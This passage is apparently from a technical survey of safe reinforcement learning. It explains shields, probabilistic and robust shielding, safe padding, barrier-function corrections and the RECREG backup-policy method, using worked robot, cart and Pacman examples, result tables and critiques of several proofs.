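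Adding a deadline changes what the shield allows, because missing the deadline sends the automaton into the sink. Suppose the robot must always be safe and reach the goal within 20 steps. The long route takes ten steps, so a robot still at the start with nine steps left cannot avoid the sink. A shield for this rule lets the robot wait for up to ten steps and then forces it onto the long route.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce deadlines of this kind during training when the robot's targets move. They use signal temporal logic, in which "always" and "eventually" have time windows, and replace the automaton and game with a barrier function, a numerical safety margin. The program computes the robot's worst-case travel time to its next target. For example, suppose a robot has 30 seconds to reach a charging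 station that is 20 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. The station could be 35 metres away by the deadline. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 metres per second, it would need about 23 seconds, leaving about 7 to spare. When the spare time runs out, the program adjusts the robot's action just enough to get it there on time. For several targets, it adds up the worst-case travel times along a planned sequence.

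The method assumes that the robot can move in any direction at once and that the designer knows the maximum speeds and disturbance. In one simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it satisfied the formula at a rate of 99.56% during learning. With a moving charger and two randomly moving targets, the rate was 95.2%. The failures were mainly late arrivals, which can occur because the program relaxes the constraint when the robot's speed limit makes it impossible to satisfy. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting delay. Both constrained agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the rewarded area.

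### When some risk is unavoidable

A safety game does not include the probabilities of events. Suppose the cart's brakes fail with probability 0.001 at each step, leaving the speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make them fail at every step until the cart reaches the stairs, so a cart at speed 1 is doomed even with a hundred free cells ahead, and the shield would never let the cart move.

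Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest violation probability that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Let v(a) be this value and v* the lowest value of any action in the same state. The shield allows an action a if

δ · v(a) ≤ v*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. If the safest action has no risk at all, any δ above 0 limits the agent to actions without risk. This shield therefore blocks the robot's short route just as a zero-risk shield does.

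Jansen and colleagues applied the method to Pac-Man, using models of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observations in small mazes. To make the computation feasible, they left the food out of the safety model, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on a single processor core. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

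| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without / with shield | Score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 |

The shield helped in every maze, but its effect on the number of wins shrank as ghosts were added. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being encircled. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also contribute. If ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, Pac-Man is trapped, but each separate risk is low because he could escape either ghost alone by running the other way.

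In a second experiment, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings had little further effect.

### Small risks that add up

An action's risk is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. The shield doesn't require this, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation highly likely.

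*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these δ-shields don't guarantee any particular limit on total risk. In a version of one of its examples, a robot has to cross a loose plank, from which it falls with probability 0.1. It first passes two shortcuts, each over another plank with the same risk. Its total risk is 10% if it takes neither shortcut, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. At each shortcut, a shield with δ = 0.5 compares the lowest remaining risk if the robot takes it (0.19) with the lowest if it doesn't (0.1), and allows it. Under a 20% limit, the second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot skipped the first, but a δ-shield uses only the current state. With ten shortcuts, the same shield would allow a total risk of 69%.

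A shield with memory can solve this problem, but it cannot always meet the ideal of making every policy safe while leaving already safe policies unchanged. The classical shield does both when the permitted risk is 0. However, Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

Their proof works roughly as follows. A robot starts in building A or building B with equal probability. Each building has a safe corridor and a door that leads to a fall, and the permitted risk of falling is 50%. A policy that uses the door in only one building falls half the time, which is just within the limit. A policy that uses the door in both always falls. When the robot reaches for the door in A, the shield has no information about whether the robot would also have used the door in B. If the shield blocks the door, it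 interferes with a safe policy. If it allows the door in both buildings, it also allows the policy that always falls.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of one property. An optimistic shield is computed as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. It never interferes with a safe policy but can allow unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield is computed as if the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. It keeps every policy within the limit but blocks far more than necessary. A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, it could allow the door in A and block the one in B, or the other way round.

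They also build safe shields step by step from an agent's recorded choices. The program starts with the classical shield. It then allows a recorded choice in the situation where the agent made it, but only if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The program updates the shield between episodes because an update during an episode could allow the door in A in one run and the door in B in another, each time starting from the same cautious shield. The agent could then always fall.

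The next table gives three of their results for agents trained without regard to safety. Each cell shows the violation probability and, for shielded agents, the share of their choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield is a variant that can permit some risk even when a risk-free action exists.

| Task and permitted risk | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield updated between episodes |
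|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, allows 2% | 0%, allows 2% | 10.0%, allows 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, allows 77% | 47.9%, allows about 100% | 4.7%, allows 84% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, allows 21% | 24.0%, allows about 100% | 16.0%, allows 54% |

The additive δ-shield tended to act either like the classical shield or like no shield. The new shields used much of the permitted risk, although in a few other tests an additive δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more. All these results assume that the program is given the exact transition probabilities.

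### Shields from sampled transitions

In most reinforcement learning problems, the transition probabilities are unknown. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and build a shield that accounts for the estimation error. For each transition, they compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. These intervals define a robust MDP, in which an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities that the intervals permit.

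Their shield keeps a violation budget, which is the risk that the agent may still take. It works as follows:

1. The budget starts at the permitted violation probability.
2. The agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a budget to every state that could follow. Each state must get at least the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from there, and a state in the unsafe sink gets 1.
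3. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected next budget, under the worst permitted probabilities, is no higher than the current one.
4. The environment moves to its next state, and the agent continues with the budget it assigned to that state.

If the robot with two routes has a budget of 0.05 and the risk of the short route is known to be 0.1, it can take this route with probability at most 0.5. This is the mixture that solved the constrained problem earlier, but the shield enforces the limit from the first training episode. If the risk is uncertain, the limit is stricter because it is based on the upper end of a confidence interval. After 10 falls in 100 sampled attempts, a 95% interval for the risk is about 0.05 to 0.18, so the robot may take the short route with probability at most 0.28. After 1,000 falls in 10,000 attempts, the upper end is about 0.106 and the limit rises to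 0.47.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe for the robust MDP and that the shield can accept every safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues because the agent has to divide its budget in advance. In the example with two buildings, it must assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, before it knows where it will start. This assignment gives the shield the missing information about the other building. However, the learning algorithm must also learn to choose budgets, whereas the shields by Heck and colleagues work with any agent.

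The guarantee holds for the real environment with the same confidence as the intervals, for example 95%. It requires the outside knowledge described earlier, either a list of the possible transitions or a lower limit on their probabilities.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, in a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a game of Pacman. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Once a shield existed, the agents met the required level of safety, and their rewards rose towards those of agents with a perfect model as the number of samples increased. Agents whose shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when samples were few. The proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements, because each measurement used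 only 15 episodes, and an agent with a 10% risk of a violation per episode has a 21% chance of completing all 15 without one.

The sampling phase takes place before the shield exists and includes every dangerous action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator for it.

### Using a shield in an ordinary training program

Shielding has seldom been used in reinforcement learning research, partly because few tools connect the two fields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that adds shields to environments written for Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface. TempestPy is based on Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments.

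The user supplies a safety property, a risk threshold, a model of the environment in the language of the PRISM model checker, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. In the example given, the property concerns the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training. It can then either restrict the agent to a list of allowed actions, which leaves out those above the threshold, or replace those actions with the user's chosen fallback, such as braking. If every action in a state is above the threshold, the list contains only the least risky ones. Restricting the agent in this way requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions.

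TempestPy also handles stochastic games, in which some events are random and opponents choose others. The shield assumes the worst behaviour from the opponents but uses the actual probabilities of the random events. For the cart with unreliable brakes, the shield therefore gives little weight to the possibility that the brakes fail at every step.

The user still has to write the model. To help, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. The software generates the PRISM models for these worlds, and a user with a different environment can study them as examples.

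The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. If a robot can always choose between a safe step and one with a 4% risk of a fall, a threshold of 0.05 allows the risky step every time. After 50 risky steps, the probability that the robot has fallen is 87%. With a threshold of 0 and no limit on the number of steps, the shield gives the same guarantee as the classical one if the model is right and the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

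## Safeguards learned during training

A shield computed before training needs a model of the environment. Without such a model, the agent must learn to recognise danger while acting, and it may violate the specification before it has learned enough. Three methods try to keep such violations rare. In each, a program estimates before every action whether the action could lead to a violation, and blocks or changes it if the risk is too high. The methods differ in what the designer must supply at the start, which largely determines how safe the first episodes are.

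### Looking ahead as far as the robot can see

In their 2020 work on safe padding, Hasanbeig and colleagues start from the way a novice learns to fly a helicopter. The pilot lifts the machine slightly off the ground, lands at once, and hovers a little longer each time. Their agent also begins with a small set of actions that it treats as safe, the safe padding, and enlarges it as it learns. Besides the task automaton, the method needs three inputs:

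- a first guess P_a of how the agent's own actions work, which may be wrong;
- an observation radius r_o, within which the agent can read the labels of surrounding states;
- a critical probability p_critical, the estimated risk at which an action is forbidden.

The observation radius can prevent the first fall, because a robot that sees the stairs from two cells away can find out that they are unsafe without falling down them.

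At each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the visible states whose labels would not send the automaton from its current state into a non-accepting sink.
2. It sets u(x) = 1 for every state x on this list and u(x) = 0 for all others. Then it repeats the update u(x) ← min_a Σ P_a(x, a, x′) u(x′) for the listed states H times. The result is the lowest probability of staying on the list for H steps.
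3. It calculates the risk of each action a in the current state s as U(s, a) = 1 − Σ P_a(s, a, s′) u(s′).
4. It discards all actions with a risk of p_critical or more and keeps the κ safest of the rest.
5. From these it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − r_p U(s, a), where Q is the ordinary Q-learning estimate and r_p is the reward for progress towards acceptance.
6. After the move, it updates P_a from the observed outcomes.

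In a state the agent hasn't visited, κ is 1 and H equals the observation radius, so the agent looks as far ahead as it can and takes only the safest action. With more visits, κ grows until it covers all permitted actions, and H shrinks to 1.

The minimum in step 2 makes the estimate pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent will follow the chosen action with the most dangerous ones available. Consider a robot in a long corridor that ends at a staircase. It can step towards the stairs, step away or wait. Each action works with probability 0.9, and the other two outcomes have probability 0.05 each. Once the robot has learned these numbers, its estimates with H = 1 are:

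| Action | Risk with one free cell before the stairs | Risk right next to the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the stairs | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Step away | 0.05 | 0.10 |

When there is one free cell between the robot and the stairs, a step towards them can't make it fall, but the estimated risk is still 0.81 because the next step might. The threshold of 0.82 that Hasanbeig and colleagues use in their first experiment is therefore safer than it sounds. It lets this robot walk up to the stairs and then forces it to step back. A threshold of 0.80 would stop the robot from choosing to walk up to them, but it could still end up there when a move goes wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose 0.82 because it is close to the 85% chance that an action works in their grid. A designer who doesn't know how slippery the floor is can't tune the threshold this finely, and they advise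 more cautious settings for an unknown environment.

Two features of the method weaken the protection. After the first try of an action in a state, the update sets the probability of the observed outcome to 1, so if the program moves along an icy edge once without slipping, it estimates that the same move carries no risk of slipping. The program also looks fewer steps ahead as it gains experience, even though braking distances stay the same. If a heavy vehicle needs ten steps to stop, a program that looks only one or two steps ahead will miss many of its doomed states.

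### What safe padding achieved

In the first experiment, a robot had to reach a target in a 20 × 20 grid by crossing a bridge between unsafe cells. It moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed in place 15% of the time, but it started with a model in which every move worked. It could see two cells ahead. In the second experiment, Pacman had to collect two pieces of food while avoiding ghosts that chased him 90% of the time and moved at random otherwise. The table shows how the training episodes ended.

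| Task | Training episodes | Violations without padding | Violations with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

The grid result is impressive because the robot had to take a risky path to succeed and never fell. By the 3/N rule used earlier, 500 episodes without a fall put the average risk at no more than about 0.6% per episode. The padding also let the values converge after 170 episodes instead of 500.

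In Pacman the padding cut the number of captures by about four fifths, but roughly 2,150 remained, which is acceptable in a game but far too many for a physical vehicle. Hasanbeig and colleagues also write that without the padding Pacman needed 80,000 episodes for his first win, but their table has him winning 47% of 20,000 episodes. Both figures can't describe the same experiment, so the comparison of learning speed in this game deserves little weight.

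No theorem limits the number of violations during training. The theory covers the final policy and relies on Q-learning converging, which is no longer guaranteed if the program permanently blocks an action. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that an optimal policy would never take such an action, but they concede that the threshold can change the final policy when safe and optimal actions conflict. For example, the robot whose long route is closed will never learn to reach the goal if the threshold blocks the short route.

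### The smallest correction that keeps the robot safe

Safe padding counts visits to individual states, which is impossible if positions and speeds are continuous. Cai and Vasile use equations of motion instead. They write the change of the robot's state s under an action a as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s),

where the designer knows f and g but not the disturbance d, which might come from a slope or a wrongly measured mass. A Gaussian process estimates d from the robot's own movements. This is a statistical method that fits a smooth function to measurements and supplies a margin of error for every state, wide where there are few measurements and narrow where there are many. If d is smooth enough, the true disturbance lies within the margin with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and δ depends on the chosen width of the margin. For a cart with four state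 variables and δ = 0.01, this is 96%. To keep a whole run safe, the margin has to hold at every state the robot passes through.

The designer also supplies a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The program then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. If h is the distance to the stairs in metres and α is 0.5 per second, a robot at 4 metres may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot at 1 metre at up to 0.5. At the edge the limit is zero. If the floor slopes towards the stairs and adds an estimated 0.2 metres per second, with a margin of 0.1, the program subtracts the worst case of 0.3 and allows the robot to drive at 1.7 metres per second from 4 metres.

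Many robots control their acceleration, not their speed, so an action affects the distance to the boundary only through the second derivative of that distance. For these robots, Cai and Vasile use an exponential control barrier function, which applies a similar condition to as many derivatives as necessary.

When the learned policy proposes a forbidden action, a small optimisation problem (a quadratic program) finds the smallest change that makes it acceptable. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second at 4 metres on level ground, the correction is −1 metre per second and the robot drives at 2 metres per second. The paper's formula minimises the size of the resulting action instead of the size of the correction. The policy's proposal would then have no influence on what the robot does, so the paper must intend what its text describes, a "minimal perturbation" of the proposed action.

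### When no correction is strong enough

The method takes the barrier function as given. Cai and Vasile make the strong assumption that the robot can always stay inside the safe set, and they name learning the barrier function as an open question. In the shielding example, a cart moving at speed 3 with two free cells ahead can no longer avoid the stairs, although its distance h from them is still positive. A barrier function based only on where the stairs are therefore doesn't identify the states from which the robot can still avoid them. Finding one that does means solving the same problem that the shield's backward computation solves for finite models.

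Because motors have limits, the quadratic program may have no solution. The program therefore relaxes the condition by a slack variable ε, which it keeps as small as possible by means of a large penalty. If ε is always zero, the robot stays in the safe set with the probability given above. If ε can be as large as ε_high, the robot only stays approximately within the larger set

h(s) + ε_high/η ≥ 0,

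where η is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how fast the robot may approach the boundary in one time step. With ε_high = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a robot near the stairs may end up half a metre past the edge. For a painted line on a warehouse floor this would be a useful guarantee. At the top of a staircase it is worthless. The designer also doesn't know ε_high in advance, because it depends on the situations that the robot gets into.

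### Recording a violation that did not happen

The correction keeps the robot safe but interferes with learning. Cai and Vasile train their policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses a critic network to estimate the value of each action and an actor network to choose actions. Both learn from stored transitions, and training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Suppose the program stores the proposed 3 metres per second together with what happened after the correction: the robot moved closer to its goal and did not fall. The critic then learns to assign a high value to driving at the stairs at 3 metres per second. The actor gets no training signal to slow down by itself, and it tends to stay at the edge of the safe set, where it depends on being corrected.

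Their remedy, which they call exploration guiding, changes the stored transition whenever the correction is not zero:

1. The usual reward is replaced by a negative one, −50 times the size of the correction in the experiments.
2. The program moves the automaton to an unsafe sink state, although every label so far contains "safe".
3. It stores the action that the policy proposed, not the one the robot carried out.

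In the example, the stored transition starts at 4 metres in the automaton state "waiting", contains the action "3 metres per second" and a reward of −50, and ends in "violated", although the robot is still on the landing. The transition represents roughly what the proposed action would have led to without the safeguard, so the agent can learn about the fall without the robot actually falling.

Because the penalty is proportional to the correction, the critic's estimate rises as the proposed speed approaches the permitted one. The penalty is 25 at 2.5 metres per second and 5 at 2.1. With a fixed penalty, the agent would learn that all these speeds are bad but not which way to change them. The sink removes the rewards that would otherwise follow. Without it, a penalty of 5 would hardly discourage a policy that needs a small correction on the way to a new stage of the task, which earns a shaping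 bonus of about 100. Storing the proposed action instead of the corrected one matters because the actor has to learn about its own choices.

When the sink is used this way, visits to it count corrections rather than accidents, so a designer who wants to know how often the robot was really unsafe has to run a second automaton that reads only the true labels. The published algorithm also has no step that ends the episode or restores the automaton after a correction. If the algorithm is implemented exactly as written, one correction in the first second would leave the automaton in the sink for the rest of the episode, and the robot would get no more practice at its task during that time. A program can avoid this by changing only the stored copy of the transition.

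The barrier condition is also stricter than the safety rule. A robot driving at 3 metres per second from 4 metres away may still be able to brake in time, but the program corrects it and records a violation. So even if the optimality proof discussed earlier had no gap, the method could only find the best policy among those that never need a correction.

### From a balancing pole to a Mars crater

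Cai and Vasile tested the method in four simulated environments, each with an endless task and a finite version of it:

| Environment | Endless task | Safety rule | Error in the known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Visit two regions again and again | Cart within 2.4 metres of the centre, pole within 12 degrees of upright | 30% |
| Inverted pendulum | Swing between two angles | Never drop below horizontal | 40% |
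| Car among obstacles | Visit five regions in order, repeatedly | Avoid obstacles and stay in the workspace | 25%, plus random noise |
| Mars rover | Visit ten spots and return to the start, repeatedly | Stay out of the Victoria crater | 25%, plus random noise |

The effect of exploration guiding was measured by training agents with the barrier correction but without the changes to the stored transitions. On the cart, the guided agent performed as well as an agent without any safeguard. Without guiding, the corrections disturbed exploration and the agent performed worse. It also kept steering the cart close to the limits, where it broke the rule more easily. On the pendulum, guiding made the corrections shrink sharply during training and sped up learning.

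The experiments also measured the share of training episodes without a violation, over ten independent training runs for each setting. The barrier correction raised this share, and guiding raised it further. These results support the three changes as a whole, but the tests switch them on or off together, so they don't show whether moving the automaton to the sink has any benefit beyond that of the negative reward.

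Each final policy was run 200 times, with near-perfect reported success. An important part of this success came from a separate design choice, training one actor and one critic for each automaton state so that each pair learns only one stage of the task. Versions with a single pair did poorly on the complex endless tasks. The runs were as long as the training episodes, at most 5,000 steps for the rover, and random noise still caused some failures.

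The safeguard requires solving a quadratic program at every step, which lengthens training. On the endless rover task, with 20,000 episodes of up to 5,000 steps, training took 40.4 hours with the safeguard and 22.7 without it. On the other seven tasks, the safeguard added between 0.4 and 3.9 hours.

### A second policy that only avoids the sink

RECREG, the method by Goodall and Belardinelli, learns two policies at once and needs no barrier function. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy ignores the task and minimises the probability of ever reaching the unsafe sink. The method works for any safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, so it covers the requirement that the valve stay open for three seconds as well as G safe.

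The backup policy receives a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe state. Eventual discounting does not reduce this penalty when it comes later, so entering an unsafe state after a thousand steps counts as much as entering one on the next step. The policy with the lowest penalty therefore also has the lowest violation probability.

When the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes this action and the backup policy controls it from then on. If this risk is below a limit ε_t for the current step, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses one.

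This estimate is far less pessimistic than the one in safe padding. In the corridor, the step towards the stairs had a risk of 0.81 because the calculation assumed that the robot would keep walking into danger. If a backup policy immediately turns the robot round and walks it away, the risk is about 0.05. The estimate in Recovery RL, an older method with a backup policy, falls between the two. It measures the risk of the combined behaviour, in which the task policy remains active. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL therefore blocks actions unnecessarily.

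The task policy must also learn from its rejected proposals. The program sets the value of a rejected action to 0, even though the robot never carried it out. If all rewards are zero or positive, no permitted action can have a lower value, and the program breaks ties in favour of permitted actions. The policy therefore stops proposing actions that the safeguard would replace, which is also the purpose of the stored violation in the method by Cai and Vasile. This fails if rewards can be negative. If every step carries a penalty, for example, 0 may be the highest value available, and the policy would keep proposing rejected actions.

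### Dividing the permitted risk among the steps

Suppose a run may violate the safety rule with probability at most ε. RECREG gives every step its own limit ε_t, and the limits must add up to no more than ε. For an episode of T steps, each step can have ε/T. For a run without end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²),

which adds up to exactly ε over infinitely many steps. With ε = 0.2, the first step has a limit of 0.122, the second 0.030 and the tenth 0.001. The robot with two routes may therefore take the short route, with its risk of 0.1, at the first step. If it waits for one step, the shield blocks that route for good, although the robot has used none of the permitted risk. Equal shares over 20 steps would allow 0.01 each and block the route from the start.

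A theorem states that the shielded robot stays within ε whatever the task policy does, if two conditions hold: the step limits add up to at most ε, and the backup policy on its own has a risk below ε from every start state. The proof overlooks one case. Let ε be 0.05, so that the first two limits are 0.030 and 0.0076. The robot has to begin by crossing a loose plank, where every action has a risk of 0.049. This is above the first limit, so the backup policy takes over and crosses. On the other side, the task policy picks a shortcut with a risk of 0.007, which the second limit allows. The total risk is

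0.049 + 0.951 × 0.007 ≈ 0.056,

which is more than 0.05. The proof assumes that the risk before the last action of the task policy is covered by the step limits, but the crossing was not. The error can at most double the permitted risk, and it disappears if the backup policy is free of risk at the start. Otherwise the designer should subtract the backup policy's initial risk from ε before dividing up the rest.

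Fixed limits leave much of the permitted risk unused, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget. After each step, the program subtracts only that step's risk of a violation and divides the remainder by the probability of avoiding one. With a budget of 0.2, a robot that survives a step with a risk of 0.1 has (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11 left.

This uses the budget better but can exceed it when the next state's risk depends on chance. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to hall A, where the robot falls with probability 0.38 even under the backup policy, or to hall B, where it can stay safe. The average risk is 0.19, so a budget of 0.2 allows the action. The robot could not have fallen during that step, so its budget in hall B is still 0.2, and it may take a shortcut there with a risk of 0.19. Its total risk is then 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.285. To stay within the limit,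 the robot would have to set aside 0.38 for hall A in advance and keep only 0.02 for hall B. ProbShield, an earlier method by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, divides its budget this way, as does the robust shield described above.

### Three levels of knowledge

Everything depends on how well the program can estimate the risk of an action. RECREG has three modes for this:

| Mode | Transition probabilities | How the program finds the risk | When the safety limit applies |
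|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | known | calculates it before training | from the first step |
| Model-based | estimated from counts | calculates it with the estimated model | once the agent has tried every action often enough in every state |
| Model-free | never estimated | learns it directly from experience | in the limit of endless training |

The two learning modes look only H* steps ahead, on the assumption that if an action's risk of an eventual violation reaches the limit, so does its risk within H* steps. Thomas and colleagues make a similar assumption about doomed states. This is plausible when the accident follows soon, but less so for slow hazards. For the robot with a 0.001 chance of falling at every step, the risk within ten steps is only about 1%.

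In model-based mode, the program estimates the probability of each next state by dividing the number of times an action led to that state by the number of times the agent took the action. The theorem for this mode requires the agent to try every action in every state a minimum number of times. For a small environment with 100 states, 5 actions, a look-ahead of 10 steps, a permitted error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a minimum of about 160 million tries per action in each state. The agent would need far fewer in practice. As with the shields built from sampled transitions, the required tries include the dangerous actions, so the guarantee applies only after the agent has taken them.

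In model-free mode, the program keeps a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps. The estimate for an action moves towards 1 if the next state is unsafe. Otherwise, it moves towards the estimate for the next state with one fewer step remaining and the backup policy choosing the actions. Checking an action takes a single table lookup. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that in all three modes the task policy converges to the best one that the shield permits. For the two learning modes, this requires infinitely many visits to every state and action, so the result applies only in the limit of training.

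The theorem on total risk also requires a backup policy that is safe enough from the start states. In exact mode, the program computes one before training. In the other modes, the backup policy begins untrained, so at first the shield may replace a risky action with one that is no safer.

### How well the backup policy worked

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested RECREG in small tabular environments, including grid worlds and a simple Pacman. They compared it with seven other methods, among them Recovery RL, several CMDP algorithms and an LTL method based on reward alone. Over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, RECREG reached the required probability of safety in almost all environments, except mainly some of the larger ones, where exploration and estimation are harder. The other methods varied more and often earned less reward where they were safe. These figures cover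 only the end of training, so they don't include earlier violations.

A second test compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which also needs the true transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | Safety, RECREG / ProbShield | Return, RECREG / ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 / 0.990 | −21.4 / −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 0.978 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
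| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.985 | 26.3 / 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.995 / 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every environment, although ProbShield can in theory use the permitted risk better. This is probably because ProbShield's agent has to learn how to divide the risk budget as well as how to do the task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, within the margin of error. The convergence proof assumes rewards of zero or more, so it doesn't cover media streaming, where the returns are negative, unless the program shifts the rewards.

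For larger problems, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a system that learns a neural network model of the environment and trains its policies on runs simulated with that model. Before each action, the program simulates possible futures in which the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It estimates the risk as the share of these futures that contain a violation.

The test was the Atari game Seaquest, which the agent sees only as images. In one version, the submarine had to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. In the other, it had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the program looked 50 steps ahead, enough to cover the deadline. Averaged over five training runs, RECREG scored higher than two other safety methods built on DreamerV3 and kept the violation rate low. In the first version, this result is weak evidence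 of the shield's effect, because the rule resembles good play and an unconstrained agent also rarely broke it.

The safety theorem doesn't apply to these runs. The program allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits add up to 270 instead of a number below 1. The low violation rate is an experimental result that depends on how accurate the learned model is.

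### What each method must know before the first step

The evidence on violations during learning is uneven, because the three groups of researchers measured different things.

| | Needed beforehand | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe padding | a rough idea of the agent's own movements, a view of nearby labels, a risk threshold | none in 500 grid episodes, 10.8% of 20,000 Pacman episodes, no proven bound |
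| Barrier correction | most of the equations of motion, a valid barrier function, a safe start | fewer than without the correction; a proven bound if the condition never has to be relaxed |
| RECREG, exact | all transition probabilities | within the limit, apart from the backup policy's initial risk |
| RECREG, learning modes | a look-ahead length | no bound until the estimates are accurate |

The rows differ most in how the agent learns about a hazard it has never touched. In safe padding, the agent reads the hazard's label from a distance. With a barrier function, the designer specifies the hazard's location in advance. In RECREG's learning modes, the agent has neither source of information, so it first learns about the stairs by falling.

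With estimates stored in a table, the robot may have to fall more than once. If 20 cells border the staircase, each has its own entry for the step over the edge. Starting from estimates of 0, the program blocks that step in a cell only after the robot has fallen from there, so the robot could fall up to 20 times. A neural network can generalize from one cell to the next, but it can also wrongly treat harmless cells that look similar as dangerous. Starting from estimates of 1 wouldn't reliably prevent falls either. The program would treat every action as dangerous, so the backup policy would be in control from the first step, before it had learned where the stairs are.

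## Wrong labels, impossible specifications and clauses that do no work

Penalties, resets, constraints and learned safeguards all use the automaton's record of violations. Even a correctly built automaton can produce a misleading record if its input labels are wrong. A correct record is still little help if no policy can satisfy the formula, and it may be credited with safe behaviour that the agent would have learned without it.

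### One false alarm is permanent

Suppose the robot's safety label comes from a camera system that wrongly reports danger with probability 0.001 at each step. The first false alarm moves the automaton to "violated", and no later label moves it back. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the program records about 63% of safe runs of this length as violations.

The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these false alarms from a real hazard with the same probability. With γ_B = 0.99 they do little harm, but with γ_B = 0.9999 they lower the value of staying at the goal from 1 to 0.09. If the discount factor is close enough to 1 for late violations to affect the value, late false alarms affect it too. Resetting the automaton would help only if someone could tell that the alarm was false.

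The opposite error is a missed hazard. If the camera overlooks a pit one time in ten, the automaton usually registers the fall a step or two late, because the robot is still lying there. But if the robot drives across a flower bed in a single step, one miss leaves the violation unrecorded. If the camera misses half of such violations, a 5% limit on recorded violations allows an actual rate of 10%. If it never recognises the flower bed, the agent gets no signal that it has violated the specification by driving there.

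A designer can reduce false alarms by making the automaton enter the sink only after two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, this lowers the chance of a false entry within 1,000 steps from 63% to about 0.1%, but the automaton then misses every violation that lasts only one step.

### Keeping a belief about the automaton state

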